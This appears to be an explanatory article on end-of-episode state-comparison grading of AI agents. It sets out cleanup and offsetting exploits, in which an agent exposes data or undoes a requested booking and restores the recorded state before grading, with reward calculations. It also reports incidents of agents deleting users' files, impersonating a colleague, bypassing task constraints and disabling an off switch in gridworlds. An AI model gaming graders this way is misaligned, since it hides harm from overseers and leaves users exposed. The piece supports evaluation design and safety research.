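# Offsetting and cleanup exploits against end-of-episode state comparison

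## How an agent's episode is graded by comparing states

An AI agent is a language model that can operate software. It reads a request, then repeatedly calls tools, such as a calendar or an order database, and reads the results. Developers want to grade each run, or episode, automatically so they can compare agents on benchmarks and train them. A common method is end-of-episode state comparison, in which a grading program compares the state of the software after the run with a reference state. The comparison doesn't cover what happened during the run, so an agent can sometimes escape a penalty by changing things back before the run ends.

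The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from a fixed starting point until the agent stops or runs out of time. The *state* is everything true of the environment at a given moment, which in business software mostly means the contents of databases. An *action* is one thing the agent does, such as calling a tool or sending the user a message. The *reward* is the score that training is designed to increase, and a *penalty* is an amount the designer subtracts from it.

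Thinkingbox, a test environment from Microsoft, combines these pieces in a typical way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes 507 tasks in it, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Each attempt begins with a database reset. The agent then talks to a simulated customer and calls tools, receiving zero reward at every step until the end. Checks then run on the final state and the side effects the system has extracted, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. This result is both the benchmark score and the training reward.

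This double use makes the grader's accuracy more important. A missed mistake makes a benchmark score slightly too high, but during training it means the agent keeps learning from a signal that doesn't discourage the mistake.

A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that the task did not ask for. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. In the first, a robot has to get from one point to another quickly, and a vase stands in the shortest path. Breaking the vase is a side effect, because the robot could have gone around it. In the second, a robot has to make an omelette. Breaking the eggs is just as irreversible, but it is not a side effect, because the omelette can't be made without it. A grader therefore has to separate the changes the task needed from those it didn't, rather than penalize all change or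 all irreversible change.

### Two things to check

A grader must therefore verify that the requested change happened (the *postcondition*) and that nothing else changed (the *frame condition*). *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) applies these terms to agent benchmarks. They come from the study of program specifications, where *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) examined how to specify what a procedure leaves unchanged.

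The second job is easy to forget because people rarely state it. *Extracting Frame Conditions from Operation Contracts* (Niemann, Hilken et al., 2015) illustrates it with a model of a smartphone that has an operation for playing the next song. The postcondition requires that the song counter go up by one and that the speaker play the song at that position. A phone that ends up with a new speaker at a different volume, an extra song in its playlist and less calling credit than before can still satisfy this postcondition.

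Repairing every specification by adding "and nothing else changes" would make the grader fail some correct work, because a requested change can require others that the specification doesn't mention. On the same phone, deleting read messages means moving them to the trash. The postcondition mentions only the trash, but the messages also have to leave the inbox, since another rule of the model forbids a message from being in both places.

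Abrich tested how well two existing benchmarks do both jobs. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena runs browser tasks on the business platform ServiceNow. Abrich took correct runs, introduced one deliberate fault into each, and checked whether the benchmark's own grader rejected the result. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, but they were less reliable at catching additions. One task asks the agent to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests, but a run that sent one of them twice also passed. In all, six runs with a confirmed duplicate passed. WorkArena's form grader, when called once after submission, passed all 36 runs that had filled in a field the task didn't ask for. Abrich designed the faults after reading the graders' source code, so these numbers don't measure how often agents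 make such mistakes. They do show that a grader can check the postcondition strictly but the frame condition loosely.

### Agent-Diff, step by step

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) presents a benchmark with an explicit frame condition. The benchmark uses replicas of the office services Slack (messaging), Box (file storage), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. The agent works on these replicas by writing code that calls the services' programming interfaces. The 224 tasks are split fairly evenly among the services, and their shortest solutions take between 1 and 24 calls, with a mean of 5.3.

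Each replica keeps its state in a relational database, with one table for users, another for messages, and so on. Whatever its name in Slack or Box, an operation can change the database only by inserting, updating or deleting rows. Every run starts from an identical copy of the database that no other run can write to, so any difference at the end comes from the agent's actions.

The system copies all the tables immediately before the agent starts and again when it has finished. Comparing the two snapshots gives the *state diff*, which has three parts:

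- added records, which exist in the second snapshot only;
- deleted records, which exist in the first snapshot only;
- modified records, which have the same identifier in both snapshots but differ in at least one field.

The task's requirements are written as assertions about this diff. Each assertion names one of the diff's three parts, a table, some conditions on the fields, and the number of records that should match. One Box task tells the agent that a text file about Argentina's economic crisis has two copies, one in the wrong folder. The agent has to delete the misfiled copy, read the other, and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. Two assertions check that the misfiled file is among the deleted records and that the other file is among the modified ones, with its new tag. The required number matters because it can catch duplicates. AppWorld's dinner task lacked such a count,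 and when Abrich added counts to the two faulty sets of tests, the tests rejected every duplicate and still passed every correct run.

Some fields change as a by-product of any edit, such as the timestamp that records when a row was last updated, so each task has a list of fields to ignore. The benchmark's makers reviewed these lists by hand. The lists are meant to solve the inbox-and-trash problem, but they depend on someone having thought of every legitimate by-product in advance.

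Then comes the frame condition, which Pysklo and colleagues call a closed-world invariant. Every change in the diff must either match an assertion or involve only ignored fields. If a single change is left over, the score for the whole task is zero:

clean = 1 if the diff contains no unexplained change, and 0 otherwise

task score = clean × (number of assertions satisfied)

In a task with ten assertions, an agent that satisfies eight and does no other damage scores 8 out of 10. If it also deletes an unrelated file, it scores 0. A separate, stricter pass mark requires all ten assertions and a clean diff.

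The score depends only on the diff, and Pysklo and colleagues state explicitly that the agent's action trace, the log of what it did, is not used. Two runs with the same starting and ending snapshots get the same score, whatever happened in between.

The tables also limit what can count as a change. Pysklo and colleagues regard notifications, analytics and caching inside the services as irrelevant to evaluation because the agent can't observe them, so the replicas don't have to reproduce them. This is reasonable for measuring whether an agent can use an interface, but less so for measuring side effects, because a person who receives a stray notification can observe it.

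### Comparing with a goal state

An older benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), compares final databases instead of checking assertions about a diff. It simulates customer service for a shop, with 115 tasks, and an airline, with 50. For each task, annotators write down the correct database-changing calls. These calls produce the goal state, and the agent's final database must be identical to it. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will do whichever saves more money if only one is possible. The correct outcome is the return and no other write to the database. The agent's messages must also contain two amounts of money that the customer wanted to know.

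Comparing the final state with a complete goal database only works if there is exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the customers' instructions to remove all ambiguity, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to find any that remained. Unlike a complete goal database, Agent-Diff's assertions can leave some details open.

Under τ-bench's published rule, a run fails if a stray change is still there at the end, because the final database then differs from the target. Pysklo and colleagues therefore seem wrong to object that τ-bench checks only the target state and misses accidental changes to unrelated records. The rule does not check how the agent reached the final state, however. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy requires, and still earn the full reward.

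### Why designers grade the end state

The main alternative is to compare the agent's calls with an expected sequence, but most tasks have many good solutions. For example, an agent may be able to search and list in either order. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) argues for end-state grading because many different trajectories can be correct, as long as they lead to the target state. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic came to the same view from practice. Their article *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that tests of exact call sequences were brittle because agents regularly found valid approaches that the designers hadn't anticipated. It says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

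A grader also can't rely on the agent's own account. A booking agent may announce that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. Pysklo and colleagues report a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect files in a Box "hub". Box introduced the programming interface for hubs after the training cutoff of most of the tested models. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried the wrong interface, got empty responses, and declared the task complete. A grader that compares snapshots detects the failure because the expected records are missing from the second snapshot.

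Another option is to have a second language model read the transcript and judge it. Such judges are flexible, but they can give different verdicts on the same run, cost more than code, and need calibrating against human graders. Code that compares two snapshots gives the same answer every time. Speed also matters, because training needs a huge number of verdicts. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,000 artificial environments with 10,000 tasks, and used 1,024 running copies of environments for each training step.

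Every task in Agent World Model comes with code that compares the database before and after the run, but a language model makes the final decision based on the code's findings and the full trajectory. Wang and colleagues argue that grading by code alone relies on the assumption that success can always be determined from the state, which is fragile when environments time out or save only half an update. They included the language model to reduce misjudgements caused by faulty environments, but because it reads the trajectory, it could in principle also notice a side effect that was gone by the end of the run.

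Keren and colleagues acknowledge that end-state grading leaves out efficiency, intermediate rewards and the quality of the interaction. They use it anyway because it is simple and because people usually report τ-bench results that way. It also leaves out temporary damage.

### The general form

Research on side effects has a formula that covers these graders and many others. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent, at every time step *t*,

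r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The state *s′* is the *baseline*, the reference state for measuring the agent's impact. The function *d* is the *deviation measure*, which turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. The weight β is the penalty per unit of deviation. Suppose that the penalty for breaking something is 5 points, that a shortcut that breaks a vase is worth 1 and that an omelette is worth 50. Then the agent walks around the vase but still breaks eggs to make the omelette.

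End-of-episode state comparison applies the penalty once, to the last state:

total reward = task reward − β · d(final state; baseline)

Agent-Diff roughly fits this form. Its baseline is the starting snapshot, with allowances for the requested changes and the ignored fields. Its deviation measure is 0 if the diff is clean and 1 if it isn't, and the weight is whatever the agent has earned on the task. One stray record therefore incurs the same penalty as a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues criticise a deviation measure with the same property, under which an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking the other ninety-nine.

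In the end-of-episode version, the penalty depends only on the final state, which allows two exploits. In a *cleanup exploit*, the agent causes a side effect during the episode and avoids the penalty by restoring the recorded state before grading. In *offsetting*, the agent undoes its own earlier action to move the state back towards the baseline. This can destroy what the user asked for if the agent has already collected the reward for it.

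## Causing a side effect and restoring things before grading

A penalty that depends only on the final state is *path-independent*, like a hiker's net gain in altitude. A hiker who climbs a mountain and returns to the car park has the same net gain, zero, as one who stayed in the car.

Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Write Dₜ for β · d(sₜ; baseline), the penalty the agent would owe if the run stopped at step t. The grader charges only Dₙ. When the baseline is the starting state, D₀ is zero, and so

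Dₙ = (D₁ − D₀) + (D₂ − D₁) + … + (Dₙ − Dₙ₋₁)

because everything else on the right cancels. An action that moves the state away from the baseline adds a positive term to this sum, and an action that moves it back adds a negative one. The end-state penalty therefore amounts to a deposit scheme, in which the agent pays when it causes a side effect and gets all of the money back when it reverses it. That is fine as long as reversing the change also reverses the harm.

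In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction for business software. Their program, EffectMatch, compares the lasting changes an agent's operation makes with the changes an application approved beforehand. It can use either write events, which retain every write, or state differences, which keep only the net change. If an agent marks an invoice as paid and then changes it back to pending, this produces two write events but no state difference.

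Their tests also give some idea of how often different sequences of actions produce the same final state. Of the 206 public tasks they used in shopping, customer support and travel, nine involve writing to the data but finish with no net change. The researchers also introduced a fault by repeating one write call in each task, and replayed each task three times. In 480 of the 618 faulty runs, the final state was the same as without the fault. Most of these repeats were probably harmless, since cancelling an order twice gives the same record as cancelling it once, and no agent chose to make them. But comparing snapshots can't distinguish harmless extra actions from harmful ones that leave the same final state. EffectMatch also worked from snapshots on these tasks. It never saved a wrong final state in the faulty runs, but that result doesn't cover changes that an agent makes and reverses before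 the comparison.

The same holds for Thinkingbox, whose side-effect measure Li and colleagues describe as a summary of persistent changes to the database.

### The shared folder

In a made-up example, an agent has to share a report with one colleague, and it succeeds if the colleague has a copy at the end. The agent receives a reward of 1 for success, minus 0.05 for each tool call and 0.5 for leaving a folder public.

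The careful route takes 6 calls. The agent finds the report, looks up the colleague's account, checks where that colleague can receive files, exports the report, uploads the copy and confirms that it arrived. As a shortcut, the agent can make the whole folder public and then import the report into the colleague's workspace through the public link, which takes 2 calls. With a third call, the agent can make the folder private again, and the colleague keeps the copy.

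The returns are:

- careful route: 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 0.70
- folder opened and left open: 1 − 2 × 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.40
- folder opened and closed again: 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85

The designer presumably added the penalty to make the agent careful. It does stop the agent from leaving the folder open, which now gets the lowest reward. But the policy with the highest reward is to expose the whole folder briefly and then close it, which scores 0.15 more than the careful route.

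A designer who notices this might try a larger penalty. It doesn't help:

| Route | Calls | No penalty | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Opened, left open | 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −4.10 |
| Opened, closed again | 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The penalty appears only in the middle row. Without a penalty, the agent does best to leave the folder open. Once the penalty exceeds 0.05, the deduction for the extra call, the agent does best to close the folder. The careful route is never the best of the three, however large the penalty on the final state.

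### When restoring pays

For the general condition, let V be the return from the careful route. Let g be the shortcut's gain, meaning what the agent saves by taking it before any penalty or restoring. Let k be the cost of restoring and P the penalty that restoring avoids. Then

careful = V

shortcut, side effect left in place = V + g − P

shortcut, state restored = V + g − k

Restoring scores higher than leaving the side effect in place when k, the reward lost by restoring, is less than the penalty P. It scores higher than the careful route when k is less than g, the shortcut's gain. The cleanup exploit is therefore the best policy when both conditions hold, as they do in the example, where g is 0.20, k is 0.05 and P is 0.5.

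An end-state penalty can still work when restoring things lowers the agent's score by more than the shortcut raises it. Suppose making the folder public wipes out separate access settings on five files, and the agent has to reset each one with its own call. Restoring them now takes 0.25 off the score, which is more than the shortcut gains, so the careful route scores 0.70 and the shortcut with cleanup scores 0.65. If restoring is impossible, k is effectively infinite, and any penalty larger than g is enough to deter the agent. The penalty therefore works best against permanent damage, which is what most people worry about most, and worst against changes that are easy to make and reverse, such as access permissions, settings and temporary accounts.

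So far the agent has always restored the state successfully. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q and pays the full penalty when it fails. The expected return from the exploit is then

V + g − k − (1 − q) · P

In the example, causing the side effect and then restoring things beats the careful route only if q, the probability that the restoration succeeds, is above 0.7. With a penalty of 5 instead of 0.5, q has to be above 0.97. A larger penalty helps here because a failed restoration loses more reward, but this protection depends on the agent sometimes failing to restore things, so it shrinks as agents improve.

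The example penalizes each call, but many graders don't. Thinkingbox gives only a final reward of 1 or 0, so the exploit has an advantage there only if it succeeds more often than the careful route. It might, because the careful route's six calls may leave more room for mistakes than the exploit's three. If the careful route succeeded in 80% of attempts and the exploit in 95%, the exploit's expected reward would be 0.15 higher. Limits on the number of steps have a similar effect, because an agent that runs out of steps gets no reward.

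The agent can learn to do this without knowing about the penalty or reasoning about it, because reinforcement learning makes whatever scored well more likely. If the agent sometimes opens the folder and sometimes closes it afterwards, the runs in which it does both get the highest scores, and training reinforces the combination. The agent has to happen upon the combination first, and a model that already tends to tidy up after itself would find it sooner than one that never does.

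### A grader that never charges for the detour

*Agent-Diff*'s closed-world rule penalizes extra changes, which gives an agent an incentive to undo them before grading. Many graders have no such rule, a more common weakness that is easily confused with this exploit. Under those graders, neither the side effect nor the cleanup affects the score.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a benchmark with 729 tasks on three business platforms. Its validators don't check that the rest of the state is unchanged, so a run that created two problem records instead of one still passed.

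The same paper reports a workaround by agents that could use only a fixed catalogue of tools. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, no tool gave them the data they needed, and their most frequent write was to create a script on the server, which can run arbitrary code with all the privileges of the agent's login. Whether the script was still there at the end did not affect the score.

In the folder example, the column with no penalty shows an indifferent grader, where leaving the folder open earns 0.90 and closing it earns 0.85. Such a grader slightly discourages cleanup because the extra call gains nothing. If the ServiceNow benchmark added a penalty for every leftover change, an agent that created a script would have a reason to delete it before finishing, but not necessarily a reason to stop creating scripts.

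That would still be an improvement, because a folder that is public for a few seconds is usually less dangerous than one that stays public for a year, and a deleted script can't be misused later. The penalty reduces how long the side effect lasts, but it doesn't make the agent stay within the request.

Failing to detect a side effect is also different from rewarding its reversal. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compared each write an agent made with what the user had authorized, and found unauthorized writes in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. A check of the goal alone would pass all of these runs, but that isn't evidence that any agent made a change and then reversed it to get a better score.

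### What restoring leaves behind

How much the exploit matters depends on what effects, if any, remain after the agent restores the recorded state. For example, an agent sorting a long list may write a temporary file, read it back and delete it. If nobody else used the file and it didn't fill up the disk, it did no harm and the penalty should be zero. Penalizing it would only teach the agent to avoid a sensible way of working. Briefly making a folder public is also harmless if nobody could have found the folder while it was public.

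*L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, shows what this kind of reversal needs to be dependable. Before a tool changes a file, the software saves its old contents so an undo can restore them byte for byte. The software does not promise to undo operations that reach the network. It can restore the agent's own state but "cannot recall what the world already saw".

The most worrying case is when the agent restores the recorded state but doesn't undo the consequences. If it makes a folder public and then private again, a stranger may have downloaded a salary list in between and will still have the copy. An agent can also delete a message from a channel after ten people have read it, or stop a service and restart it after customers have failed to place their orders. In each case, the snapshots from the start and end of the episode can be identical even though the harm remains.

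Formal definitions of reversibility have the same problem. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines a side effect as reversible if the software running the agent can return a single object to its earlier state from a recent snapshot, without anyone else's cooperation, and as irreversible if the software can't restore the earlier state of "the affected world" by itself. Opening a folder to other people counts as reversible if the object is the folder, but as irreversible if the affected world includes people who looked inside. The classification can therefore depend on whether anyone looked, which the folder's permissions don't record.

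This is harder to study in a sandbox, because the replicas in a benchmark usually contain no strangers who might download a file during the few seconds when it is public. The exploit is therefore harmless during training, and even a complete log of the run would show no harm to anyone. Harm becomes possible only when the agent repeats the exploit in a workplace with other people, so a designer has to judge the action by what it would risk there.

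Restoring can also be imperfect in ways that the comparison misses, often because the first change destroyed the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* (2026) addresses this problem in systems where several agents work at once and one agent's changes may have to be undone. Its example is a command that deletes a database, after which the database's contents can't be recovered from what remains. *CoAgent* therefore splits each tool into three parts. The first saves whatever an undo will need, the second makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state. An ordinary agent taking a shortcut makes no such preparation. If four named people had access to the folder before the agent made it public, and the agent didn't save their names, setting the folder back to private locks them out.

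The grader penalizes the agent for this only if the state diff includes the list of people. A wrong update time, which *Agent-Diff* ignores, rarely hurts anyone, though it could affect a backup program that copies only recently changed files. The danger grows with the number of ignored fields, since the agent can fail to restore any of them without penalty.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested recovery with ordinary files, the version-control program Git, a small database and three web browsers, and found that it depended on what had been saved beforehand, on later changes and on the recovery method. Later changes matter a good deal outside a sandbox. Suppose an agent edits a shared document, a colleague adds a paragraph, and the agent then restores its saved copy of the original. The colleague's paragraph is lost, but a grader that compares the document with the starting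 snapshot would find nothing wrong because the two match. *Agent-Diff* uses isolated databases, which prevent this problem but also give agents no practice at avoiding it.

Finally, an end-of-episode comparison misses effects that the snapshot doesn't record. *CoAgent* gives external mail and payments as examples of operations that cannot be reversed. Its software makes an agent wait before such an operation until every agent with priority over it has finished. The comparison can detect an unwanted email only if the environment stores sent mail in one of the compared tables. *UndoBench* (2026) makes a similar point about repeated requests. An agent that loses its connection during a payment and tries again may pay twice, and a grader that reads only the final answer can pass the run.

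These effects don't require a cleanup exploit, because there is no penalty to avoid. But an agent can still cause them while using one. If the file service emails everyone in the company when a folder becomes public, restricting the folder again restores its permissions but leaves the emails in everyone's inbox. Zhang and colleagues describe a related case inside a database, where marking an invoice as paid automatically inserts a notification. An agent that reversed only the change to the invoice would leave the notification behind.

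### Tidying and reward-driven restoration

The agent goes wrong when it opens the folder despite having another way to do the task. Once the folder is open, the user and the designer both want the agent to close it. This makes the exploit hard to recognise from the restoring action alone, since a conscientious agent that had opened the folder by mistake would make the same call.

An agent might restore things to avoid a penalty or out of ordinary tidiness. The penalty is probably the reason if the agent restores things only in environments that penalize leftover changes, or if it restores the fields that the grader compares and neglects the ones that the grader ignores. It would also help to know whether the agent opens folders more often once it has learned that closing them again avoids the penalty, because ordinary tidiness wouldn't produce that increase.

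The agent's written reasoning may offer a clue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. If an agent wrote that it should close the folder before the checker ran, that would be fairly direct evidence. The absence of such a remark would mean much less, since training can reinforce a habit even if the model never writes down the reason for it.

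### Documented cases

The clearest reports of agents restoring what they changed concern a skill that developers teach on purpose. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports training agents to revert their own changes after long runs, while protecting work that belongs to a simulated user. The reason is that requests to revert or clean up files are risky in a workspace where users or other agents are also making changes. OpenAI tested this on difficult, long runs:

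| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Reverting the changes was the task here, so this is not a cleanup exploit. But the result bears on whether models could carry out the exploit, which requires restoring things easily and reliably. GPT-5.5's score of 0.52 is below the 0.7 that makes the exploit worthwhile in the folder example, though the comparison is loose because reversing a long session of edits is far harder than closing one folder. It is clearer that models are improving, since the score for perfect reversion nearly tripled from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. Stronger models have come out since.

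However, the same system card reports that when OpenAI replayed parts of its staff's coding sessions with GPT-5.5 in place of the original model, it found a significant increase in cases where the model acted as though existing work was its own. An agent that makes this mistake may "restore" things it never changed.

In some of the best-known incidents, the cleanup itself caused the damage. Joey Kudish, a developer whose complaint appears in eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, said that the model finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup that lost him data. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who explained that other deletions most commonly happened when the model tried to set up a temporary directory by changing the setting that points to the user's home directory, and then deleted the real home directory. Sottiaux calls this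 an honest mistake, and nothing in either account suggests that the model was trying to get past a grader. If anything, these incidents are the reverse of the exploit, since the cleanup made the final state worse.

Other agents change something for convenience and never change it back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, without changing the account name back.

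Their wider study covers 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. The sample can't show whether agents rarely restore things, because most of the faults were wrong beliefs and plans rather than altered records, and the researchers chose only runs that had failed. A successful cleanup exploit ends in a pass, so it would not have been included.

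Collections of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way the designer didn't intend, would be the natural place to find this exploit. But MALT, a collection that the evaluation organisation METR published in 2025, has no label for an agent that changes something and restores it before grading. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on software and research tasks. It includes 103 runs in which a model bypassed or ignored the constraints of its task without being prompted to. In one example, a model that was supposed to speed up a training script linked to the original model instead of training a new one.

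The US standards agency NIST's November 2025 overview of cheating on evaluations does not mention restoration either. It covers models that modified tests or scoring code, looked up benchmark answers online, or found a later version of the code they were supposed to fix. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs for *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) and checked their findings against reports from several evaluation organisations. They argue that two runs can produce identical final outputs and still differ in critical ways. Their table of threats includes costly actions and constraint violations, such as charging customers more than double the correct amount, but no case of an agent undoing a side effect to escape a penalty.

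Anthropic has described models altering files or records to hide misconduct, both in its reward tampering experiments and in its 2026 case studies, but falsifying a record is different from restoring the thing it describes.

One should not conclude much from the lack of cases. METR found its examples of reward hacking by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using models to classify transcripts. An agent that opened and closed a folder would have an ordinary score and no reason to use any of those words. Many of the environments in these collections also test whether code works and don't penalize leftover changes, so an agent there has no reason to use the exploit even if it could.

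The incentive to restore is therefore derived from the scoring rule, not measured. The derivation is simple and hard to dispute if the grader penalizes only the final state, but how often real agents respond to the incentive is an open question, and none of the studies above was a controlled test of it. Researchers could run such a test without much difficulty. They could take tasks with a shortcut like the public folder and train one copy of a model with no penalty for leftovers and another with an end-state penalty. They would then log every write by both agents and count how often each made an unrequested change and reversed it. If the reasoning is right, the second agent should leave fewer folders open but take the careful route no more often than the first.

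## Undoing the requested change to cancel a penalty

The kind of penalty that leads an agent to close a public folder before grading, reversing a change nobody asked for, can also give it a reason to reverse what the user requested. A hotel-booking agent might book the room, collect its reward and then cancel the booking so that the database looks unchanged. This is the most harmful form of offsetting, and it first came up in research on choosing a baseline.

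The simplest choice is the *starting-state baseline*, the state of the environment when the episode began. The *inaction baseline* is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing since then. The two differ only if the environment changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a person who eats it. Eaten sushi is a deviation from the starting state, so an agent that is only passing through has a reason to take the dish off the belt. The inaction baseline removes that reason, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. In their experiments, two of the three deviation measures made the agent take the sushi when they used the starting-state baseline. The third didn't, but only because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did. With the inaction baseline, the agent left the sushi alone under all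 three.

The inaction baseline is harder to compute because the designer has to simulate what would have happened without the agent, but it has still become common. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarizes the side-effects literature as penalizing deviations from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

In a variant of the sushi example, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break if nobody intervenes. The agent's task is to take the vase off the belt, and it gets a reward for doing so. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent with the inaction baseline can have a reason to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back. The vase would have broken without the agent, so leaving it intact counts as a deviation from the baseline, and letting it break removes that deviation.

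To illustrate the strength of the incentive with made-up numbers, suppose the rescue earns a reward of 10 and 15 steps remain after it. The agent is penalized for each step in which the vase's position or condition differs from the baseline. If the agent puts the vase back, it is penalized for four steps before the vase breaks.

| Policy | Penalty of 0.5 per step | Penalty of 1 per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
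| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue it and keep it safe | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Rescue it and put it back | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

Putting the vase back scores highest in both columns. The larger penalty makes the problem worse, because keeping the vase safe then scores lower than never touching it. Putting the vase back works because the environment rewards the agent for taking the vase off the belt and doesn't remove that reward when the vase breaks.

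Charging the penalty only once, at the end of the episode, doesn't help. If the final penalty for an intact vase is 3, keeping it yields 7 and putting it back yields the full 10, because the agent no longer incurs a penalty even for the four steps in between.

Although the starting-state baseline handles the sushi badly, with it the agent would keep the vase. The vase was intact at the start, so moving it to the floor is a small deviation and letting it break is a much larger one.

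### Earlier forms of the idea

Krakovna and colleagues took the inaction baseline from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017). Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to make a very powerful AI safe even if its designers had given it a careless goal. They proposed subtracting a weighted penalty for impact from the AI's score for its goal. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To measure the difference from this baseline, they suggested tracking millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI would have to keep its predictions for all of these close to what they would have been without it.

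"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" identifies the conflict behind offsetting, though it doesn't describe offsetting itself. If an asteroid is heading for Earth and people ask a low-impact AI to aim a laser at it, the penalty stops the AI from helping, because a world that survives is very different from the baseline, in which the asteroid hits. This AI declines the task, whereas the agent in the vase world completes its task and then undoes it. The difference comes from when each agent is rewarded. An AI rewarded only if the asteroid misses gains nothing by undoing its work. An AI rewarded for working out the right aim could, like the vase agent, collect its reward and then spoil the shot.

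Arbital's *Low impact*, a page Eliezer Yudkowsky created, describes offsetting. The page is undated but probably predates Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, since it refers only to some preliminary suggestions by Armstrong. In its example, an AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible does so and then keeps the world's annual death statistics constant, which would mean killing about as many people as the cure saves. In a milder example, an AI paints every car pink and then obscures people's vision so that they can't notice.

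An ordinary mistake underlies these examples, however far-fetched they look. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains how it arises. A designer usually rewards a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt, but often wants the task done for one of its consequences, such as the vase not being broken. In all but simple tasks, nobody can assign a reward to every consequence, so most get a reward of zero. A penalty on deviations then makes their value negative, which gives the agent a reason to undo them.

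### What the gridworld agents did

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small grid in which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each action in each state and corrects the estimates by trial and error. Taking the vase off the belt earned a reward of 50, moving carried no penalty, and every episode lasted 20 steps. The agent acted at random at first, did so less often over 9,000 episodes, and then followed its best estimates for another 1,000. The results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds.

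The researchers scored the agents with a separate performance function that the agents couldn't see. A score of 1 meant the best possible behaviour, and 0 meant that the agent had put the vase back. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98, so the penalty caused the offsetting.

They tried three deviation measures, all based on what the agent could still do from its current state:

- *unreachability* measures how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state;
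- *relative reachability* goes through all possible states and compares how easily the agent could reach each one from the current state and from the baseline;
- *attainable utility* compares how well the agent could do on a set of other goals from the current state and from the baseline.

Each measure can be discounted or undiscounted. In a world without chance events, the discounted reachability of a state *n* steps away is 0.99ⁿ, so distant states count for a little less. The undiscounted version is 1 if the agent can reach the state and 0 if it can't. The last two measures can also count either only losses in what the agent is able to do, or both losses and gains.

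Every version kept the vase safe with the starting-state baseline, but results were mixed with the inaction baseline. The table also shows how the same versions did on two other tests. In one, the agent should avoid pushing a box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. In the other, it should leave its own off switch alone.

| Measure, with the inaction baseline | Vase | Box | Off switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
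| Unreachability, discounted | put back | cornered | left alone |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | kept safe | cornered | left alone |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | put back | retrievable | disabled |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses and gains | put back | retrievable | left alone |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | kept safe | retrievable | disabled |
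| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses and gains | put back | retrievable | left alone |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | sometimes kept safe | retrievable | disabled |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses and gains | put back | retrievable | left alone |

Attainable utility that counts only losses sometimes avoided offsetting, but Krakovna and colleagues suspect this happened because its estimates hadn't converged, so it isn't a reliable exception. They left out undiscounted attainable utility for a similar reason.

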